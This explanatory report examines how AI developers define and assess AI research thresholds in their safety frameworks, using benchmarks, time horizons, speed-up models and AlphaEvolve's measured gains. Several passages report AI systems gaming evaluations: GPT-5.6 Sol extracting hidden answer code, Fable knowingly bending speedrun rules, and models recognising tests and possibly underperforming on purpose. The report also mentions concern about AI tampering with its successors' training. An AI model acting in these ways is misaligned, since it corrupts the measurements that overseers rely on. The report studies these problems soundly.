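# Real-world AI contributions to AI development as evidence for safety thresholds

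## What is an AI research threshold, and what would show that one has been crossed?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy that ties safeguards to what its most capable AI models can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each have one. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and describes the protections it wants for a model that has them. These range from limits on who may use the model to security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. The frameworks are mostly voluntary, though governments have begun to legislate on the same subject. OpenAI (2026) now explains in a separate document how its practices fit California's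 Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

All three companies' lists include ability at AI research. The companies worry about how quickly other dangers might follow from it, since a faster training program, unlike a weapon, does no direct harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that a major acceleration of AI research could produce new capabilities and new risks faster than the company's present oversight could identify them, including risks to human control of the AI system itself. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, argues similarly that AI research alone could speed things up so much that every other threat on Anthropic's list would develop very quickly. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which do the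 same in turn. Anthropic also worries that AI systems that do much of a company's research have the opportunity to tamper with how it trains their successors, and with the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe.

An AI research threshold is a level of AI research ability, or of effect on the pace of AI research, at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A threshold determination is a company's formal decision about whether a model has reached that level. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk assessment. At OpenAI, an internal committee of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

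### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold more often than the others have, which suggests that the threshold is hard to define. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. It reached the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

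Effective compute counts improvements in method as well as thequantity of computation, so a training method that is twice as efficient counts the same as twice the computation. Anthropic estimated that between early 2018 and early 2024, the computation behind the leading models grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms added another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run added a factor of 3 (this last figure was an informal guess). Multiplied together, these give about 35 times a year. AI R&D-5 meant two years of such growth in one, or 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000 times.

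In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and left a single threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic called this a working definition and revised it in April and again in July.

Under the July text, which is the present one, there are two ways to cross. One is substitution. Anthropic's models would have to be good enough to "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost no more than about five times that of the people. The other is acceleration, and it comes with several conditions:

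- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The comparison is both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
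- If the trend went on, even greater acceleration would be likely.

In fourteen months, the lowest threshold rose from the work of one junior remote employee to that of the entire research staff. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its concern at the entry-level threshold was sabotage by AI systems inside the company. The policy now covers that concern in a separate entry, for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets. But the policy no longer has an early threshold for research ability itself, and Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

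The July revision also clarified that a large AI contribution is not enough to cross the threshold by the acceleration route; the measured pace of progress has to rise. Suppose that the easy ideas in AI have run out and progress would by now have fallen to half its old pace, but AI assistance has restored it. AI is then doubling the pace of progress, yet the measured pace is flat. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and here the trend might well continue as it is, with the slowdown from other causes offsetting AI's contribution. One can object that the slowdown may be temporary, in which case AI's contribution would raise the measured pace only once the slowdown ended. Anthropic admits in the passage explaining its reasoning that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

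OpenAI's wording has been more stable. It sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can carry out fully automated AI research, which either of two signs would show. The leading indicator, which should appear early, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", where an agent is a model that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. The lagging indicator, which appears only after research has been automated, is an improvement of a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace that can be sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

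That text dates from April 2025 and is due for replacement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after a security incident known as the Hugging Face breach, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI considers the document, most of it from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it now builds. The old levels seem to remain in force. In September OpenAI was still using the 2025 test for Critical cyberattack capability, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement.

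Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, two of them concern AI research. One applies when people's use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

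### What a company owes once it has crossed

The consequences of crossing a threshold differ a good deal, and they affect how much proof a company will want before it makes a determination. At OpenAI, reaching High for self-improvement requires stronger security controls. At Critical, the company is to stop further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI describes High as a milestone by which it must have made real progress on the safety research and security that Critical would demand. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, ailabwatch judged the High bar "not too high", reasoning that models below it are not frightening in this respect.

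Anthropic has softened the consequences of crossing its thresholds. In 2025 it presented its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it attached specific safeguards to each threshold. At AI R&D-4, the policy called for security against theft by non-state attackers and a written case that the risks from models with the wrong goals were acceptably low. At AI R&D-5, it called for at least security against theft by state-level attackers.

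The present policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans at the AI research threshold include ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical development work that AI systems search for problems, and risk reports that outside experts review. The recommendations go much further. They call for developers to be able to argue that even the best-equipped attackers could not cause catastrophe with the model, and that insiders with full access, including the chief executive, could not either. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level have strong safety measures, until its own match theirs. In other situations, it says only that it would strongly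 consider a pause. It argues that if careful developers stop while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. On paper, a determination that the threshold has been crossed now binds Anthropic to less than it would have in 2025.

### Ability and effect

Most AI research thresholds are either ability thresholds, which concern what a model could do if someone set it to work, or effect thresholds, which concern what has happened to the pace of progress.

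| Company and text | Ability threshold | Effect threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost | Capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI (Critical), April 2025 | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
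| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

All three companies have ended up with one threshold based on what a model can do and one based on its effect on the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's High level fits neither type neatly. It is about impact, so a model that nobody used would not reach it, but the impact is on researchers' work and not on the pace at which models improve. Anthropic's February 2026 formula also mixed the two types, because it was about a model's ability to produce an effect, compressing two years of progress into one.

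This distinction determines what kind of evidence can show that a threshold has been crossed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Field evidence comes from the use of AI in actual AI development, such as improvements a model found, code it wrote, hours it saved, and changes in how fast new models get better. A benchmark is at least the right kind of evidence for an ability threshold, even if it has faults in practice. In 2025 Anthropic was willing to rule out that a model had crossed either of its AI research thresholds by using a much easier test, which was whether the model could perform a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that failed this test was surely not capable of working as an automated researcher.

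No such test can exist for an effect threshold, because the pace of progress depends on more than the model. It also depends on how many people use the model and for which parts of their work, on the chips available for experiments, and on how much checking the output needs, none of which the test measures. Two companies with the same model would have identical scores on every benchmark, but one might run thousands of copies on its research day and night while the other, afraid of leaks, lets its staff use the model only to tidy up their code. The pace of progress might double at the first company and stay the same at the second, and only the record of what the two companies did would show it.

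Anthropic's acceleration route is open if the company observes *or expects* a doubling in its pace of progress, and an expectation could start from test results. But a forecast based on a model solving 90% of a set of tasks is only as reliable as the field evidence connecting that score to the pace of progress. The company would need to know how much of its work resembles the tasks, and how its pace changed when earlier models scored 50% or 70%.

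Benchmarks still play an indirect role. To establish that capabilities are improving twice as fast, a company needs a measure of capability, usually a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The company looks at how quickly that score rises from one model to the next over months or years, and the level of any single score matters little. Anthropic also asks for attribution, the judgement of how much of an observed gain AI caused. If a company doubled its computing power and then progressed twice as fast, the speedup would not show that automation had contributed.

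Ability thresholds also need field evidence, though the need is less absolute. No benchmark covers everything a company's research staff do in a year, and much of that work, such as deciding which of forty ideas should get computing time or noticing that a result looks too good, has no known correct answer to score against. Whether models can replace staff "at competitive costs" depends on what they cost to run on real projects, including the cost of their failures and of human checking. Anthropic does not name a decisive test in its current policy, writing that it cannot yet give very specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a developer has passed a threshold.

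### From a faster task to faster progress

Most field evidence concerns something narrower than the pace of progress. A typical finding is that engineers write code several times faster with AI, or that a model made one component of a training system more efficient. For such a finding to bear on an effect threshold, the faster task has to make researchers more productive, and that has to make progress faster. Some of the gain is lost at each step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report with data up to October 2026, similarly divides its measurements into the inputs to research (coding agents, data, human labour, computing power), the process by which researchers turn these into better models, and the resulting improvements.

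The loss between the task and the researcher follows a formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl's name has been attached to since the 1960s, when he pointed out why adding processors to a computer brings diminishing returns. Take a job that used to last one unit of time. AI makes a share *p* of it *s* times faster and leaves the rest as it was. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, the other part now takes *p*/*s*, and so the whole job is faster by

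S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is 30% of a researcher's work time and AI makes it 10 times faster, work that took 100 hours now takes 73, with 3 hours of coding and 70 hours of everything else. The productivity gain, meaning how many times as much work a person does with AI as without it, is 100/73, or about 1.37. Better coding tools cannot raise it much further, because even if coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain and the gain would be about 1.43. To double a researcher's output with a tenfold speed-up, AI has to speed up about 56% of the original work.

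In practice, different parts of the work speed up by different amounts. We can extend the formula to cover this by dividing each part's share of the work by its own speed-up, adding the results, and taking the inverse. Suppose coding is 30% of the work and becomes 10 times faster, monitoring experiments is 20% and becomes 4 times faster, analysis is 20% and becomes twice as fast, and deciding what to try is 30% and does not change. Work that took 100 hours now takes 3 + 5 + 10 + 30 = 48 hours, an overall speed-up of about 2.1 times. Well over half of the remaining time goes to deciding what to try, which AI did not speed up. AI's real contributions seem to be similarly uneven. OpenAI estimates that its agents, working on their own, succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involve launching them, and 25% of tasks that involve writing code for the systems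 that run finished models.

Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when AI makes coding faster, researchers write code that they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart or a quick test of a doubtful idea. This code has some value, which the formula leaves out, but usually less than the work they would have done anyway. The change in mix also makes *p* easy to get wrong, because *p* has to be the share of time from before the speed-up. Suppose a researcher reports that coding takes 10% of her time today and goes 10 times faster with AI. Without AI, today's work would take 100 hours of coding for every 90 hours of everything else, which gives a gain of 1.9. But if she would not have written half of today's code without AI, the gain on the work she used to do is nearer 1.5. Checking the AI's output lowers the gain further, because it adds hours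 to the part of the work that AI has not made faster.

The last link, from the researcher to progress, depends on compute, the supply of chips on which a company tests its ideas and trains its models. A researcher who thinks of experiments twice as fast still waits in the same queue to run them. A simple model, which economists know as the Cobb–Douglas form, puts it like this:

progress = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

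Progress here means improvement per year, and labour is the number of researchers times their productivity gain. The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much labour matters relative to compute, so 1% more labour brings roughly *a*% more progress. With compute fixed and *a* at 0.5, doubling labour multiplies progress by the square root of 2, about 1.41. Doubling progress takes four times the labour, and the fivefold pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator takes 25 times as much. A 1.37-fold rise in output, like that of the researcher whose coding became ten times faster, speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.17.

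| Value of *a* | Progress from doubled labour | Progress from the 1.37 gain | Labour for doubled progress | Labour for fivefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 1.10 times | 10 times | about 210 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1.17 times | 4 times | 25 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 1.25 times | 2.7 times | 10 times |

The table shows how much depends on *a*, and its value is disputed. One argument for a low value is based on budgets. In this model, a company that spends its money sensibly will spend the fraction *a* of its research budget on labour, so a laboratory that spends three dollars on research chips for every dollar of salary would have an *a* of about 0.25. Those who expect a higher value answer that better researchers need fewer chips, because they choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early, and that AI researchers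 might do all of this better than people. AI can also make the training software more efficient, in which case compute is not really fixed.

The form of the equation may be wrong too. In it, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If some experiments have to be large, the supply of chips limits progress no matter how much labour a company adds, and the figures in the table are too optimistic.

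A survey in OpenAI's report allows a rough estimate of *a*. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without agents, the agents raise productivity by a factor of about 1.67. Using that factor and the 30% of compute in the equation gives a value for *a* of about 0.41. This is weak evidence because it rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but the estimate falls inside the disputed range, on the side where compute matters more than labour.

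Anthropic makes the same general point in a footnote to its threshold, where it says that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress. Researchers mostly work on algorithms, so their part has to go three times as fast for overall progress to double. With *a* at 0.5, that takes nine times the labour, compared with the 1.37 times that the tenfold faster coding delivered.

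## What can benchmarks say about a model's ability to do AI research?

RE-Bench, the best-known test of AI research ability, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. In one, a model must speed up a script that adapts a language model to a new use, without changing the script's results. METR scores the model on how much it improves the starting program and compares that score with those of human experts on the same problem. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress in eight hours. RE-Bench is now part of a larger METR suite of software tasks. When METR expanded that suite in January 2026, it acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that relatively few of the tasks were still too hard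 for the latest models.

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results by rerunning its code on its data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the success rate at about 20% in 2024. Fifteen months later, models had saturated the benchmark, scoring too high for it to distinguish between them. On SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a real bug in an open-source project, scores went from low single digits to saturation in two years. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, may also be close to saturation. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a score of 88.8 for Sol and 88.0 for the older GPT-5.5. Benchmarks often saturate below 100% because some of their questions are ambiguous or have no solution.

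Companies also write their own tests, and Anthropic built one from its researchers' daily work. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with a Claude model had chosen badly. Various Claude models then saw each session up to that point and proposed the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test is useful for comparing Claude models with each other, but because Anthropic picked the 129 moments for the researchers' mistakes, it's poor evidence that any of the models has better judgement than the staff.

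### The time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed using the time that a task takes a person. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates instead. It then runs the model six times on every task, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

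P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. A model with a horizon of 10 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of success on tasks of two and a half hours and a 20% chance on tasks of 40 hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty.

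The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

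The horizon used to double about every seven months. More recently it has doubled about every four.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | about an hour and a half |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
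| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | no reliable figure |

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the Mythos Preview estimate. The interval is wide because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so there is almost no data to fit the curve beyond that length. METR now marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable in its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives would lower the recent estimates for 50% success and often raise the estimates for 80% success.

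Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

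*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated the measurements with far longer tasks and some that require judgement. The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Models did less well on the judgement tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

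The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that judgement is hard to grade. Another is that the human completion times used for comparison in the new suite are mostly estimates. Timing people on tasks this long would be expensive. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed in other work, having three people do one 40-hour task costs $18,000, and fifty such tasks cost $900,000. If the horizon doubles every four months, the length of the tasks METR needs and the cost of timing each one will double at the same rate.

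### The training-code test

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model being tested rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was achieving about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up.

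The 52-fold speed-up compares the running time of one small program before and after the model worked on it. It doesn't measure the speed of research or of the model's own work. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a real-world training speed-up. If Mythos Preview could speed up Anthropic's real training runs by the same factor, a single model would have supplied more than a year's growth in effective compute at the historical rate of about 35-fold a year.

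The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows how much the starting point matters. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR asked six models to improve on a March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with gains of about 1% and 1.5% respectively.

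People also find the speedrun code hard to improve. METR estimates that each further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that fail. On the starting code in Anthropic's test, a person who reaches a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours has made the equivalent of 139 successive 1% gains, at roughly two to three and a half minutes each. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain, but even if the true figure is a tenth of 16 hours, a 1% gain takes more than 25 times as long on the speedrun as on the test. A company's real training code is probably more like the speedrun, because its engineers have already spent years making it faster.

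Newer models can improve code that others have already optimised. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a similar contest, in which the program learns to classify small images. Anthropic's Fable cut the best known time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had found no improvement. Fable also gamed the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade much of its solution.

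Anthropic's test covers only part of a researcher's job, because someone else has already set the goal and the measure of success. If this kind of optimisation takes up 5% of a researcher's time, then by Amdahl's law a model that did it instantly would raise her output by about 5%. Faster training code would also free chips for other experiments, which could matter more, but the number freed would depend on the code actually in use.

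The test does show progress between models. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4 had on the same assignment eleven months earlier. It also did far better than a skilled person would in a working day.

### What high and low scores prove

A company can run a benchmark before anyone uses the model for real work, which is when it has to decide on safeguards. METR (2026), for example, had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, on five tasks that included a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Evaluators can repeat a test when a result looks odd, and they can give the same test to models from different companies. Field evidence takes months to build up, can't be rerun in the same way, and is hard to compare across companies because no two do the same work.

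Benchmarks are also good for ruling out an ability. Suppose a model able to replace a company's research staff would pass a test 98% of the time, while only 10% of models without that ability pass. If a model fails, the odds that it has the ability fall by a factor of 45. If it passes, they rise about tenfold. If models improve until 90% of those without the ability also pass, a failure still lowers the odds by a factor of five, but a pass raises them by only 9%.

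Once models saturate a benchmark, it can no longer show that they are below a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 test, a set of software tasks of two to eight hours, could clear a model only if the model failed. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least twice the upper end of that range. A model like Mythos Preview would therefore probably pass, but passing was never meant as proof that a model could do a researcher's job.

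A low score can also mislead if the evaluators used poor tools or gave the model too little computing time. They can fix that with effort, but a model that does badly on purpose is a harder problem. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR writes that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better as a result, and that capable models may also hold back on tests of ability. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* covered 19 tests of models' alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) and 36 tests of their capabilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model with that skill could in principle behave well on the alignment tests and underperform on the capability tests. METR has improved its automated monitors to catch deliberate underperformance, but a low score is now weaker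 evidence of inability than it was when models could not recognise a test.

Training, on the other hand, can make scores overstate a model's ability to do AI research. Developers improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good grades. This works best on tasks that a program can grade, as in coding and mathematics, and most benchmarks consist of program-graded tasks. METR keeps some of its tasks private so that models can't memorise the answers, but a developer can still train on thousands of similar tasks. The model's score then partly measures practice at that kind of task.

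### Tidy tasks and real work

A task that a program can grade needs a clear goal and a definite test of success, and much research has neither. Kwa and colleagues found in their original study that models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that scores dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. METR also studied code changes that recent AI agents made for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark, and found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

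In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's internal figures can be roughly compared with METR's time horizons. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October figures gives a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, nearly twenty times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He argues that extrapolations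 from METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. According to Faisal's summary, Naam estimates the horizon in real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and puts the extrapolated horizons at 33 and 41 times as long.

I would not take these ratios at face value, because METR and OpenAI measure hours differently. METR times people who have never seen the project, such as a new contractor, and it thinks this probably overstates how long an expert would need. OpenAI's estimates are for work inside OpenAI. If a task takes an OpenAI researcher two hours, an outsider might need a day, most of it spent learning how the company's systems fit together. This difference could explain some of the gap between two hours and a week. The growth rates are more comparable, and OpenAI's agents did improve quickly, roughly doubling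 their success rate on the shorter tasks between March and October.

Evaluators could respond to saturation by writing harder tests, and METR has done so twice in 2026. But longer tasks take longer to write, time and grade, and the most informative ones call for judgement, which no program can grade reliably. AI companies already have a large supply of such tasks in their own research, where staff give models long, vague assignments every day and usually find out later whether the results were good.

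By mid-2026 Anthropic and METR were both looking beyond benchmarks. Anthropic conceded that public benchmarks cannot show how AI affects the pace of AI development, and published internal data on code, staff surveys and the success of its agents. In June METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but with access to the model and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Three months later METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR's five tasks could help answer only the first question.

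## Which improvements to AI development can be traced to an AI system?

Some field evidence consists of individual pieces of code that engineers can trace to an AI system and whose effects in use they can measure. The best-documented examples come from AlphaEvolve, a system for improving computer programs that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Google has used it on its data centres, its chips and the training of its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it has slightly sped up the training of the models it depends on.

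### How AlphaEvolve works

To begin, a person supplies a description of the problem, a working program (often a naive one) and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any solution automatically. For training code, the score might be the running time, with a score of zero for code that gives wrong results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out:

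1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with the person's instructions.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. It compiles and runs each changed program, and the evaluator scores the result.
4. It adds the best of the correct programs to the database, from which the next round draws.

At launch, AlphaEvolve's language models were Gemini Flash, which is fast enough to try many ideas, and Gemini Pro, which suggests fewer but better ones. If AlphaEvolve kept only the top-scoring programs, its database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. It therefore keeps several separate populations of programs, or keeps good programs of different lengths and complexity, because a clumsy program with an unusual idea may be a better starting point later.

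A fixed program runs AlphaEvolve's search loop, and the language models only write candidates for it. Google calls the system an agent, but Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, says in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that it is no more an agent than a desk calculator is. Davis was still impressed that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of candidates where its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions.

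### The gains at Google, in days of progress

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported four uses inside the company:

| Where | What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini training | How a large matrix multiplication splits into smaller ones | 23% faster operation, 1% less training time |
| FlashAttention, a routine in many language models | Low-level instructions for the chip | Up to 32.5% faster |
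| Data centres | The rule by which Google's scheduler, Borg, places jobs on machines | 0.7% of worldwide computing capacity recovered |
| Google's AI chips (TPUs) | An arithmetic circuit, from which it removed unnecessary bits | No figure |

The 0.7% comes from what VentureBeat calls stranded resources, such as idle processors on machines that have run out of memory. Assigning jobs to machines more cleverly leaves fewer resources stranded.

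We can check the two Gemini figures against each other with Amdahl's law. The matrix multiplication is a kernel, a small routine that performs one operation on the chip. Running it 1.23 times as fast cuts its time by 18.7% (1 − 1/1.23). For that to save 1% of all training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total (0.01/0.187), which is plausible for one important kernel. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have shortened Gemini's training by only about 5%. Google didn't report how the FlashAttention speedup affected training as a whole, so that larger percentage may correspond to more or less than a 1% saving in training time.

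How much is 1% in terms of AI progress? If algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year, then a saving of 1% is worth

days = 365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(g)

With *g* at 3, the kernel put Gemini 3.3 days ahead of where ordinary algorithmic progress would have taken it.

Estimates of *g* differ by an order of magnitude, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study of how quickly the computation needed for the same performance falls each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running models. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, after allowing for improvements late in training that most estimates miss. He thinks much of the improvement comes from better data.

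| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 1% saving is worth | 1% savings that make up a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.3 days | 69 |
| 3 times | 3.3 days | 109 |
| 10 times | 1.6 days | 229 |
| 50 times | 0.9 days | 389 |

The result stays small across the whole range. At a threefold yearly gain, AI would have to supply 109 extra savings of this size every year, about one every three days, to double the pace of algorithmic progress. Doubling AI progress as a whole, which takes a 27-fold improvement in Anthropic's example, would require about 219 extra savings a year, or one every 40 hours.

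The faster kernel does much the same arithmetic in less time, which is like having 1% more chips. Strictly speaking, then, it is not the kind of algorithmic gain these estimates measure. Anthropic put growth in effective compute from all sources at about 35-fold a year, and at that rate the saving equals roughly one day of growth.

The recovered 0.7% of capacity differs in that it adds to an input researchers use all year. Much of Google's capacity is not used for AI research. If research gets its proportional share, and labour and compute matter equally (an *a* of 0.5 in the Cobb–Douglas model), the pace of progress rises by 0.35%, or a little over a day of extra progress per year.

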